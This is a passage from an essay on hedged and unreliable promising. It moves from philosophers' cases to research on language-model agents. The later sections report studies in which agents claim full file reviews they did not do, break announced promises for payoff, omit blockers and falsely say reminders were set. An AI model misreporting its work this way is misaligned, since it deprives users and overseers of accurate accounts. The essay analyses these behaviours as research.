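An unreliable agent can also promise less, without hedging. Beddor imagines Jesse, who is flying home for the holidays on an airline known for delays. His mother wants to know when he'll arrive. Beddor thinks Jesse shouldn't promise to arrive by five, but can promise to take a flight that is due in at five. He has full control over most of that, and his mother now knows that the remaining risk is a late plane.

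This helps only if the smaller thing is worth having. As Liberman says, an editor who needs a finished paper gains nothing from a promise to work hard on it or to finish the first section. But two pages of comments on the student's opening argument would improve his talk even if he received nothing else.

A promisor who deals with the same person many times can also promise a total number of completed tasks. Suppose a professor finishes nine reviews in ten, and a journal will send her twenty papers this year. If her failures are independent, she has only a 12 percent chance of finishing all twenty, but a 68 percent chance of finishing at least eighteen and a 96 percent chance of finishing at least sixteen. So she could promise the editor sixteen, and the editor could plan around that. Such a promise suits promisees who don't mind which tasks fail, but it doesn't help a scholar whose paper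 goes unreviewed.

### Stating the odds

Procrastinate could give the student more information by saying, "I promise to write it, but there's a one-in-ten chance that I won't." However, this sounds like taking back the promise while making it. Her actual chance of not writing it is much higher, but the problem is the same.

Beddor's examples from other languages suggest that the problem isn't limited to English. The Mandarin example sounds absurd even though the speaker admits only to being uncertain of keeping the promise. Beddor explains sentences like "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will" by combining his rule that you should promise only what you know you will do with a matching rule that you should state only what you know.

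1. If she knows that she'll walk the dog, the second half of her sentence is false, so she has stated something she doesn't know.
2. If she doesn't know that she'll walk it, she has promised something she doesn't know she will do.

Either way she breaks a rule. Beddor suggests that listeners take "I'm not certain" to mean "I don't know", or that the rules require certainty as well as knowledge. Like Marsili, he also thinks that by promising to do something, people state that they will do it. That is why it would be bizarre for the neighbour to protest, "I didn't *say* I'd walk your dog, I only promised to."

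Absurd-sounding sentences may not reveal a rule about knowledge. "Release me! I don't know whether you will" sounds odd too, yet a kidnapped person may surely demand her release without knowing that she'll get it. Beddor replies that promises and orders differ in how people can respond to them. If a soldier promises to be home by Christmas, his wife can ask how he knows, and "I didn't say I knew, I just promised" is a terrible answer. If a professor orders a class to hand in papers by five, a student can't sensibly ask how she knows they will. This is good evidence that people who make promises ordinarily present themselves as knowing what they will do, but an honest person who lacks that knowledge may still have something useful to promise.

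#### Is it still a promise?

A promise that breaks Beddor's rule is still a promise. He compares it to stating something you don't know, which is faulty but still a statement. So "I promise, but there's a one-in-ten chance I won't" could be a faulty promise and still obligate Procrastinate.

Other hedges do seem to cancel the promise. In an example from *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, someone says he promises to come to your band's show, then adds that he isn't committed to this plan and might get a better offer.

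The speaker who might get a better offer is reserving a right to stay away, whereas Procrastinate may only be reporting how often she fails. A good test is whether "I told you it was nine in ten" would count as a defence if she didn't write the review. If it would, she promised only to write the review if it suited her. If it would only remind the student that she had been honest about the risk, she promised the review and failed to deliver it. To make clear at the start that she is promising the review, she can say, "I'll owe you this review whatever happens, but you should know that I miss about one in ten."

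That is less jarring than the original sentence, but it still breaks Beddor's rule if, given her record, she doesn't know she'll write. Beddor also considers a weaker rule that allows people to promise if they know they'll either perform or have a good excuse. This might allow Jesse to promise to be home by five, but it wouldn't help Procrastinate, because putting things off isn't a good excuse.

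She could satisfy Beddor by saying, "I promise to do my best, and I finish nine in ten," which doesn't sound odd. The student hears the same odds, but he has a claim only to her best efforts, not to the review. Whether he has lost anything depends on whether the other wording would have given him a claim to the review despite the warning.

### Does a promise bind if nobody expects its maker to keep it?

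Suppose Procrastinate says, "I promise to write it, but don't count on me." The student finds a second reader, and Procrastinate never opens the file. Has she broken an obligation to him?

T. M. Scanlon's assurance view suggests that she may not have. van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, gives the principle behind it in full. Leaving out some detail, Anna must do something for Ben, unless he releases her or she has a special justification, if four things are true:

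1. She has deliberately led him to expect that she will do it.
2. She knows that he wants to be assured of this.
3. She is trying to assure him, and has good reason to believe that she has succeeded.
4. Both of them know all this, and know that the other knows it.

On this view, promising is a way of making these conditions true. Procrastinate's warning seems to block the first and third, because she has told the student not to expect the review. He may still half expect it, but the principle leaves open how strong an expectation has to be. If a warning removes the expectation, it also removes the obligation, so professors who expect the least of themselves would owe their students the least.

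Scanlon discusses a similar case, the Profligate Pal. Pal borrows money and sincerely promises to repay it, but he has let the lender down before, and the lender doesn't believe him. Scanlon agrees that Pal ought to repay the money, but for reasons other than the promise, such as gratitude. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, finds this unconvincing because gratitude doesn't normally require people to return a gift, and the lender can make it clear that the money isn't one. The lender still thinks Pal is obliged to repay him, even though he doesn't expect him to do it.

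Shiffrin adds a case in which gratitude plays no part. Harold asks Hedda to keep an embarrassing secret. She promises, but Harold overestimates how juicy the secret is, so he is sure she'll tell, and says so. If she tells, she has broken her promise, even though he expected her to.

#### Trying to assure someone

*Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (Encarnacion 2014) also objects that Scanlon's view wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises. *Contract, From Promise to Commodity* (Encarnacion 2016) develops a repair on which trying to assure someone creates the obligation, whether or not the attempt succeeds. On this view, Pal has to repay the loan because he does his best to convince the lender.

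But this repair works better for Pal than for an honest Procrastinate, because Pal wants the lender to trust him and Procrastinate has asked the student not to trust her. A promisor who admitted she was unreliable could then avoid an obligation that would bind an equally unreliable promisor who hid it. A defender of the repair could reply that Procrastinate is offering another kind of assurance. According to Encarnacion, Scanlon thinks promises distinctively assure people that the promisor has a *moral reason* to act. Procrastinate can assure the student that she'll have such a reason, even if she can't assure him that she'll act on it.

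That reply faces an objection that Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raised in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003). According to Scanlon, the student's being assured creates Procrastinate's obligation. But her promise is supposed to assure him by showing him that she is obligated. So it seems he must be assured before the promise can assure him.

They solve this by adding a different source of obligation. Promising is a useful social practice, and people who use it have a duty to do their part. This duty gives the student a reason to expect the review, and his expectation then creates a second duty under Scanlon's principle. Van Roojen replies that the assurance and the obligation could arise together, so neither has to come first. On his account, the question is whether the student would have a good reason for his belief or would hold it only because doing so would be convenient. He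 also points out that practice theories have trouble explaining how promising began, since the first people to keep promises had no practice to support.

If a promise comes with a warning that prevents the student from expecting the review, only one of Kolodny and Wallace's two duties remains, the duty to the practice of promising. But Scanlon objects that such duties aren't owed to anyone in particular. The student would have no more right to an apology than anyone else who benefits from the practice. This doesn't fit Pal's case, since Pal surely owes the money to the lender.

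#### Handing over the decision

Views on which promises transfer authority deal with these cases more easily. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, assumes that we create a promissory obligation by communicating an intention to bind ourselves by that very act. Nobody has to believe that we'll do what we promise.

Shiffrin describes what the promisee gains. Imagine two friends who are thinking of moving to the same city. One badly wants to go, but only if her friend comes too. He is mildly in favour but has attractive alternatives. If they can only tell each other their intentions, she can't safely start packing, and she may offer favours or argue endlessly to keep him from changing his mind. A promise from him would end the argument, even if he isn't convinced that moving is best, because it would give her the power to decide whether he goes.

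Procrastinate can give the student the power to insist on the review or release her from it, and still doubt that she'll do as he decides. But she can't keep that decision for herself, which is why "I promise, but I might get a better offer" isn't a promise.

The transfer view has difficulties with other cases. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* points out that a promise to someone who later dies seems to remain in force, although nobody is left to hold the authority. It also questions whether promisors always mean to obligate themselves. Someone who borrows his brother's baseball glove and promises to look after it may only want to reassure his brother. Pal would also be bound on the paper's own view, which holds that promises express resolutions.

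The cases of Pal and Hedda make it hard to believe that low expectations cancel a promise. The student who heard "don't count on me" still has a claim to the review. But the assurance view does help explain why the warning matters. The student can't complain that Procrastinate misled him, and he may not have lost much if he arranged a second reader. A warning therefore makes a broken promise less bad, but the promise can still do harm, so a very unreliable professor has more reason to decline.

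### What she owes after failing

Missing the deadline doesn't always end the obligation. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind argue that every promise has a point, a reason to do the promised thing for the promisee's sake, which the promisor communicates when she promises. What she owes after breaking the promise depends on whether that reason survives. Nathan promised his children that he would give up tobacco, then smoked a few cigarettes at a party. He owes them an apology and still has to stay off tobacco, because his children have the same interest in his not smoking as before. Melody promised Lynn to be faithful, then ruined the relationship with a long affair. She owes an apology and perhaps some reparation, but she doesn't have to remain celibate after they separate.

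Suppose Procrastinate promised a student comments by Friday for his talk on Monday, and missed the deadline. On Saturday the comments would still help, so she ought to write them. By Tuesday they would be useless, so she should apologise and look for another way to make it up to him, perhaps by reading his next paper.

The point of a promise can also allow a substitute. In another of Riedener and Schwind's examples, Eve promises to wear her red jacket so that a friend can find her in a crowd. If she'd rather wear a yellow coat that is just as easy to spot, she generally may, provided she tells him in time. So if the student only needs good comments, and Procrastinate realises on Wednesday that she won't write any, she may be able to meet her obligation to him by finding a colleague who will write equally good ones and letting him know. She can't do this if he asked her because nobody else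 knows the subject.

A warning doesn't change any of this, because it doesn't alter what the review was for. The other answers leave her owing different things:

| What she says | What she commits herself to | What the student can plan on | What she owes if he gets no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | Nothing | Having to ask someone else | Nothing |
| "I intend to write it." | Nothing, though she should tell him if she changes her mind | Very little | Nothing, if she told him promptly |
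| "I promise to try." | A serious effort | Her effort, but not the review | An apology if she didn't really try, and further effort while it could still help |
| "I'll write it if Wednesday's meeting falls through." | The review, if the meeting doesn't happen | The review, once he hears about the meeting | Nothing if the meeting went ahead; otherwise the same as after an outright promise |
| "I promise to write it, but I miss one in ten." | The review | A nine-in-ten chance of the review | An apology, and the review itself while it could still help |
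| "I promise you two pages on your opening argument." | Two pages | Two pages | Nothing, if he got the two pages |

### The costs of hedging everything

An agent that sometimes fails might attach a warning to every promise. Each warning would be true, but together they could be nearly useless.

Suppose a professor gets a hundred requests a year. Eighty are for short reviews, which she finishes 99 percent of the time, and twenty are for long ones, which she finishes half the time. She truthfully tells everyone that her overall failure rate is about 11 percent. With the values used earlier, arranging a second reader is worthwhile only when the chance of failure exceeds one in six, so students who know only the overall rate arrange nothing, and ten of the twenty who asked for long reviews are left without one. If she had promised the short reviews outright and warned only the students who wanted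 long ones, those twenty would have known to find a second reader.

A vaguer and more alarming warning would cause a different harm. If "I can't guarantee anything" led all hundred students to find a second reader, eighty of them would be going to that trouble to guard against a 1 percent risk. They would probably soon learn to ignore her warnings, including the ones that mattered.

Marušić argues that a promise to try sometimes places an undue burden on the person who receives it. The student who hears "I'll try" has to judge how likely the professor is to succeed, decide whether to ask someone else, and perhaps keep checking on her, even though she knows far more about her week than he does. If she could find out in ten minutes whether she has time for the paper, she should do that before answering.

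The worst effect may be on the professor herself. Saying "I might not manage it" gives her an excuse in advance, and on a bad evening she may use it. If she does, she fails more often, which makes the warning more accurate and makes her feel more justified in giving it. An outright promise takes that excuse away, which is one reason the soldier might want one.

A professor who always hedges will also find it hard to show that she has changed. Shiffrin objects to taking the power to promise away from people with bad records, partly because they need it to practise keeping their word and to prove that they can. D'Cruz and Kalef would let Procrastinate promise reviews again once she has overcome her procrastination, but a year of promises to try won't provide clear evidence that she has, since nobody can be sure which of them she kept. She would do better to make small promises without hedges.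 If she promises two pages by Tuesday, she and the student will both know on Tuesday whether she wrote them.

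## How often do language-model agents break their word, and do they know it?

Procrastinate's student can check on Tuesday whether the two pages have arrived, but people who use AI agents can often check far more. An *agent* here is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run programs or send messages, so it can work through a job in many steps. The software around the model usually logs each use of a tool, so if the agent reports it has read all fifty files, anyone with the log can see which ones it opened.

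Researchers have used logs, games and simulated errands to count how often agents fail to do things they could have done. Promising something it could never do is a different mistake, which a system may also make. Some of the failures counted are *lapses*, in which the agent loses track of a commitment or acts on it at the wrong time, and gains nothing by it. Others look like *strategic breaches*, in which the agent abandons a commitment because doing so serves its goals better. We can't observe a model's motives directly, but we can observe what makes it fail more often. Lapses should increase when the agent has more to keep track of, and strategic breaches when breaking the commitment gains the agent more.

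### Forgetting a commitment

Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right time *prospective memory*. If you have promised to phone someone at six, you have to remember at six without being prompted, while you are busy cooking.

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested this ability with a simulated week of 80 moments. At each one, the agent has to choose an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee or toasting bread. It also has 81 tasks to carry out when they fall due, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear in the story, but the agent sees others only if it decides to check the clock, its email or another source. Eleven updates cancel, reschedule or change tasks.

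The score counts wrong actions as well as missed tasks, because an agent could otherwise score well by doing everything all the time. If an agent carries out *T* tasks correctly, misses *M* and takes *W* wrong actions, its score is 2*T* / (2*T* + *M* + *W*). An agent that completes 60 of the 81 tasks and takes 20 wrong actions therefore scores about 75 percent.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. The models averaged 65.1 percent in the best set-up, which let the agent switch on periodic reminders to check for changes. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1 percent in that set-up, though the paper's abstract reports the 65.1 percent average as its score. The agents did worse on tasks that they heard about on one day and had to carry out on another, and they did not complete more than half of these in any set-up.

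When the software reminded the agents every 30 simulated minutes, they noticed more of the cues they had to look for, but their wrong actions rose from 199 to 489 across the eight models. Keeping a written list of pending tasks cut wrong actions to 134, but the agents completed 37.5 percent of the tasks that carried over to another day, compared with 44.6 percent without the list.

An agent that acts on a cancelled task also fails to respect a commitment, because the person who cancelled the task has released the agent from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, similarly says that an agent needs permission when it carries out a scheduled action, and that permission given last week may have lapsed. The survey adds that researchers have hardly measured whether agents can tell if permission is still valid.

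*PM-Bench* covers a single simulated week with only seven tasks that carry over between days. It ran each model once in each set-up, so small differences between set-ups mean little. Several of the models were also small or dated when the paper appeared. The finding that agents have trouble acting at the right time is more secure, because agents of very different sizes all showed it.

Most of the reminders studied by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, are ones that nobody asked for. For example, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things for a while, and then says he has arrived. A good assistant would mention the cello, but it hasn't promised to. In one experiment, though, the researchers added an explicit request, such as asking for a heads-up if the user forgets, and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. That comes close to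 a commitment. These are the shares of conversations about changing situations, like the one with the cello, in which GPT-4.1 gave the reminder:

| Conversation | Nobody asked for a reminder | The user asked for one |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 57.4% | 100% |
| Short, with another request at the crucial moment | 25.0% | 60.2% |
| Long | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| Long, with another request at the crucial moment | 13.0% | 40.7% |

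The long conversations ran to 40,000 tokens, or roughly 30,000 words. GPT-4.1 never missed a requested reminder in a short conversation when nothing else was going on, but it missed two in five when the user arrived and asked for something else in the same message. These misses look like lapses, because they increased with the length of the conversation and the number of things to attend to.

The model also still had the information. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly where an object was, it answered correctly at least 98 percent of the time, even after 100,000 tokens. But the share of unrequested reminders it gave in the same conversations fell from over 90 percent to under 40, so, like Procrastinate, it failed to act on what it could report.

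Lapses are more likely when a model has to do hard work before it can keep its word. In another experiment, a model had to solve a competition mathematics problem before giving a reminder. It gave about 76 percent of reminders after the problems that took the least reasoning and about 40 percent after those that took the most. Among attempts of similar length, it also gave more reminders when it had solved the problem (47 percent) than when it had failed (38 percent). An agent asked to "fix this, and tell me before you delete anything" may therefore be most likely to delete something without warning when the fix is difficult.

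More deliberation improves recall, but it can also lead to unnecessary warnings. With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.2 gave 95 percent of the reminders users needed, but when the danger had already passed, it correctly said nothing only 44 percent of the time. Developers are also building similar improvements into memory software, and *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) tests one such system on Liu and Gabriel's simulated week.

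### Breaking a promise because it pays

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six standard games from economics in which a player could gain by breaking a promise. In one, each of three players has five tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. If all three contribute everything, each ends up with 7.5. If one player announces a contribution of five but keeps the tokens while the other two contribute all of theirs, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

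Each model saw all the announcements, including its own, and then chose its action privately. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29 percent for one of the smaller models to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers also worked out who would gain from each broken promise if everyone else did as announced. Models broke their promises in 73 percent of cases where doing so would benefit them without harming the group, and in 38 percent where it would benefit them at the group's expense, as in the token game. They also broke them in 28 percent of cases where doing so would leave them worse off but help the group, and in 19 percent where it would help nobody.

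The models broke their word more often when doing so raised their payout, so the promise-breaking looks much more like strategy than forgetting. However, the experimenters had written the announcements themselves and told each model which one it had made. They had also told each model that its goal was to maximise its payout. This was the only goal it was given, so keeping a promise that lowered its payout would have meant disobeying that instruction.

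Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. But Ismayilov and Potters's experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because people in it seemed to feel bound even by promises that nobody received. If something similar is true of models, they might keep promises they made themselves even if they break assigned ones.

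So 56.6 percent is closer to the rate at which these models drop a stated plan after someone tells them to get as much as they can, and it is not the rate at which they break their word. It still matters because companies will give such instructions to agents that negotiate for them. A buyer's agent told to get the best price may announce that it will order from one supplier and then order from another.

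### Taking a shortcut and reporting the full job

People who give work to an agent are more likely to see it break its word on a job than in a game. It might agree to do the job in a certain way, do something quicker, and report that the job is finished.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, measured the difference between how often models agree to follow a procedure and how often the tool log shows that they did. In the main task, a model had to go through fifty files one at a time, but it also had a tool that could process them all at once. Under the default wording, none of the six models followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times and used the shortcut each time.

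That result sounds worse than it is. Shin describes the default wording only as "check these files", so it is unclear how plainly the models had been told not to take the shortcut. When the instructions said not to read the files in a batch, four of the six models complied 90 to 100 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 complied only 10 percent of the time, and GPT-4o never did.

Compliance also depended on the kind of procedure. When the user asked the models to record a reason for each decision, they did so 97 percent of the time. But when they had to find and mask personal details before analysing a document, they did so in only 4 percent of sessions, even though this task offered no batch tool. Shin attributes the difference to training, which rewards models for the text they produce. Recording a reason improves that text, while masking personal details first takes effort that a reader of the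 final answer won't notice.

Shin also offers a proof that such a gap is inevitable when training rewards only text, but it establishes only that this kind of training doesn't rule the gap out. The training can't distinguish a model that follows the procedure from one that merely says it does if both produce equally good text. Developers can also reward models for what the tool log shows.

A single corrective message got the models to follow the procedure in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. The tendency therefore counts as controllable under Liberman's test.

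Shin's models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They asked each agent to review a collection of files, for example to audit a billing service's security or check a set of mathematical proofs, and to report how it had done the review. The files could all fit in the model's context at once, so the agent had no need to skip any.

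The researchers were generous about what counted as reading a file. If a single line found only in that file appeared in the log, they counted the whole file. These were the results of 1,140 runs:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% |
| Left files out and said so | 13.3% |
| Left files out and didn't mention it | 18.7% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

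Agents misled the user in about four out of five incomplete reviews. The rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

The false claims mattered to the people relying on them. Smyth and colleagues had planted faults in the files, and agents that opened every file missed 32 percent of them, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent. Agents that admitted to leaving files out missed even more, 77 percent, but their users knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

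Forgetting doesn't explain these false claims well, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. There is also no sign that the agents planned to deceive anyone. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded convincing reports because the graders couldn't check the work, or that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported and never learned to distinguish doing the work from reporting it. In either case, the agent would have learned to say that the job is done, and would keep saying so when the job gets long.

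Delegating parts of the work to other agents didn't stop the models from misleading users. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or forbade delegation. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the Claude models misled the user more often if they had delegated, and the GPT models did so no less often.

These rates come from five demanding tasks, which the researchers say they developed mostly by trying them on Claude Opus. They also say that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't show how often agents misreport ordinary work. The problem does occur outside laboratories, however. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23 percent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour (not of all sessions).

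Training against false reports has had mixed results. OpenAI found that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, and reduced them by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94 percent of their incomplete reviews. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these two newer models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, much as a corrective message did for Shin's models.

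A missing file would often be a good excuse for not finishing a task. But if the agent doesn't mention that the file is missing, its report is misleading and the user loses the chance to supply the file.

### What the agent knows about its own failures

Each agent in Smyth and colleagues' study had the information it needed to report honestly, because its context contained a record of the files it had opened. If an agent claimed to have read a file that it hadn't, it either didn't consult the record or consulted it and wrote something else. We can't tell which from the logs.

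Shi and colleagues tested whether models notice that they are breaking a promise. They had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises for awareness of the breach. Most explanations from most models either didn't mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. But the models had been asked only for "brief reasoning", so they may have noticed the change and left it out. Any game-theoretic reasoning also received the highest rating, though a model could reason that way without recognising that it was breaking its word.

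Before an agent makes a promise, it needs to be able to predict failures, which is a different ability from noticing them. The usefulness of a prediction depends on *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and results, and *discrimination*, the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail. Suppose a model succeeds at 85 percent of its repairs and estimates its chance of success at 85 percent every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which repairs are more likely to fail. Another model with the same success rate estimates 99 percent for the easy half and 71 percent for the hard half, and both estimates are correct. With the values used earlier, the second model could promise the easy repairs outright and give a warning with the hard ones.

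Early results on short-answer questions were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when these were suitably formatted. The models could also learn to predict whether they would know an answer, although these predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

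Jobs with many steps are harder to predict. Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut studied them in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). Every model they tested was overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On long tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they went on.

They also let models turn down work when failure carried a penalty. The models' choices were roughly sensible given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted jobs they should have declined. After seeing some of their own failures, some models lowered their estimates and chose better, while others didn't.

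These models factored in their expected failures when deciding what to take on, as an actualist would want, but their estimates of how often they would fail were wrong. They need better estimates rather than training to decline more readily, which would also make them turn down work they could do.

A model that starts a new conversation normally has no memory of the thirty test runs it failed last month, whereas Professor Procrastinate remembers at least some of the fifteen reviews she never wrote. Unless someone includes that record in the model's instructions or training, it has to estimate its reliability from the current task and from what it has learned about models in general, much of which describes older ones.

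### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even a correct average may be the wrong figure for a user who wants the same job done every week. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, *pass^k*, in *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on simulated customer service. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. An older measure, *pass@k*, requires only at least one success in *k* attempts.

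To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then work out what share of all the possible sets of *k* runs contain nothing but successes:

> pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over tasks

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in 17 of 20 runs. Of the 15,504 ways to choose five runs, 6,188 contain only successes, so its pass^5 is about 40 percent. Its pass@5 is 100 percent, because it failed only three times and any five runs include a success. A developer could truthfully advertise either number, but only pass^5 shows whether users can rely on the agent five times in a row. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

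Smyth and colleagues don't report this measure, but their totals limit how high it could be for much newer models. Claude Fable 5 had the best average, opening every file in 47 of its 100 runs. It had 20 runs on each of five tasks, so it can have succeeded in all 20 on at most two tasks, since three would have required 60 successes. None of the other eleven models can have exceeded two either. Grok-4.6 and GPT-5.6-terra had only 18 successes each, so neither can have succeeded in all 20 runs of any task.

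Other ways of summarising repeated runs can hide unreliability. Shi and colleagues asked each model for five decisions in every scenario and used the most common one. If a model has only two options and keeps a promise in 60 percent of its decisions, at least three of five decisions will keep it 68 percent of the time, but all five will keep it only 8 percent of the time. The majority is a fair guide to what the model tends to do, but someone who depends on the promise gets only one decision.

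Repeated runs also help show why an agent fails. Shin varied the randomness in the models' choices and found that they took the shortcut in all 45 sessions, even with randomness set to zero, so retrying would not have helped. But changing the wording took Claude Sonnet 4 from never following the procedure to following it every time. A failure rate therefore describes a model with particular instructions and tools, and the same model can have a very different rate in another company's product.

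### Who knows the failure rate?

Present language-model agents don't know their own failure rates well. They can tell to some extent which tasks they are likely to fail, but they tend to be overconfident, and their reports can't be trusted even about work they have just done. It is mostly the developers and evaluators who run the tests and keep the logs who know how often the agents fail.

Users have difficulty telling from a model's output whether it followed a procedure. Shin showed nine people the written output of 29 sessions, without the logs, and asked them to judge whether the model had followed the procedure. It had done so in 15 sessions, but the majority did not recognise any of them. Language models given the same text classified between 40 and 53 percent of the sessions correctly on average, compared with about a third for guessing. An automatic check of the logs was right at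 least 95 percent of the time.

Shin argues that no reader, however clever, could close this gap, because analysis can't extract information that a text doesn't contain. That is true, but texts differ in how much information they contain. A reader can check an agent's quotation of line 212 of a file more easily than its claim that "I reviewed everything carefully." The raters also weren't experts. Still, a user who sees only the final message is usually relying on the agent's own account of whether it kept its word.

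Developers don't fully know the failure rate either. They know how often the agent failed on their own tests with their own instructions, but a customer may give it different tasks and instructions. They could learn more by comparing the agent's reports with logs of its real work, if users agree. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI already look for false claims of success when they assess new models.

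A developer can also tell the model its success rate by adding a line to its instructions, such as "You complete about 85 percent of repairs like this one." The model could then give users a realistic figure without any insight into itself, just as a new receptionist can tell patients how often the doctor runs late. The added line would also change what the model subjectively ought to do. If the company has measured the failure rate but left it out of the instructions, the model may be promising in line with all the evidence it has, even though the company is not.

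## What should an AI system say when asked to commit itself?

Developers often don't state in a model's instructions whether it will be running when a promised act is due, which is more basic information than its failure rate. An ordinary chatbot runs only when the user writes to it. If it says "I'll remind you tomorrow" and the user closes the window, the user won't get a reminder.

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an *empty commitment* as a system's promise to do something after its current reply that no sequence of steps open to it would carry out when the time comes. Anyone who knows how the developer set up the system can tell from the reply alone that the promise can't be kept. By contrast, an agent that promises to read files and then skips them could have kept its promise, so detecting the failure requires a log of what it did later.

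A commitment can be empty for three reasons:

- *Capability failure.* No tool performs the act, as when a system without email says "I'll email you the summary".
- *Temporal failure.* The system won't be running when the act falls due, and it can't schedule anything.
- *Agentive failure.* Somebody else would have to act, and the system can't pass the request on. "A colleague will call you back" is the usual example.

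A system with a scheduler can keep a promise to remind someone, but only if it uses the scheduler. Tang and colleagues call the promise *anchored* if the system calls the right tool in the same turn, and *unanchored* if it doesn't. Some systems instead make a *false action claim*, such as "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" when they have set no reminder. The failure rate counts replies with an empty commitment, an unanchored promise or a false action claim. It doesn't count "Once you send the file, I'll review it", because the user's next message will start the system again.

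### How often small models promise the impossible

Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests that invite an answer like "I'll get back to you". Of these, 93 are for a reminder or follow-up. The rest involve watching for an event, arranging contact with a person, delivering something later or remembering a fact for next time. The researchers searched two large collections of chatbot conversations for such requests but kept none after review. They took 140 from voice-assistant commands and customer-support messages and made the other 153 from templates.

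They gave the requests to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All four are small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models' instructions didn't mention when they would run. These are the failure rates when the models played a general assistant:

| Tools | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler | 14.8% |
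| The same, plus memory between conversations | 28.8% |
| The same, plus tickets to a human team | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2 percent of replies contained an empty commitment and 8.7 percent contained a false claim. Another 41.2 percent honestly declined or told the user how to get the result some other way, so the models could often respond appropriately. The best model, Qwen3.5 9B, failed in 35.5 percent of its replies.

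Each extra tool prevented only the failures caused by not having it. Models with a scheduler almost stopped making promises that failed for lack of one, but they still promised to email people and to remember things. Some models also didn't use the tools they had. With memory available, three of the four models saved the user's preference in fewer than a fifth of their replies, yet falsely said they had saved something in 11 to 16 percent.

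The 45.9 percent figure depends heavily on the mix of requests. Without tools, the models failed on 82 percent of requests to remember something but on only 19 percent of requests to watch for an event, averaged over their roles as a general assistant and a customer-support agent. They failed on 26 percent of the voice-assistant commands, which came from real people. The problem was rare in ordinary chat a few years ago, when few people asked a chatbot to do anything later. In a sample of about 49,000 exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, Tang and colleagues estimate roughly 0.4 empty commitments per thousand replies, after correcting for false alarms.

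A larger and newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4 percent of its replies without tools and made no false claims in 5,860 replies across all the set-ups. But it was also the judge that labelled every model's replies, including its own, and it ran with a little reasoning, which the researchers had switched off in the small models. The gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it, but they make the 4.4 percent figure less secure than those for the small models.

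To check the automatic judge, two people labelled 300 of the small models' replies, including 100 that both labelled. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The judge agreed with them less well, with a kappa of 0.70. It caught 92 percent of the failures that the people found, but about three in ten of the replies it flagged were not failures according to them. It tended to mislabel honest refusals and questions as empty promises. If all such disagreements are counted as harmless, the small models still failed in at least 31.5 percent of their replies without tools.

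### Telling the model, instructing it, or checking its reply

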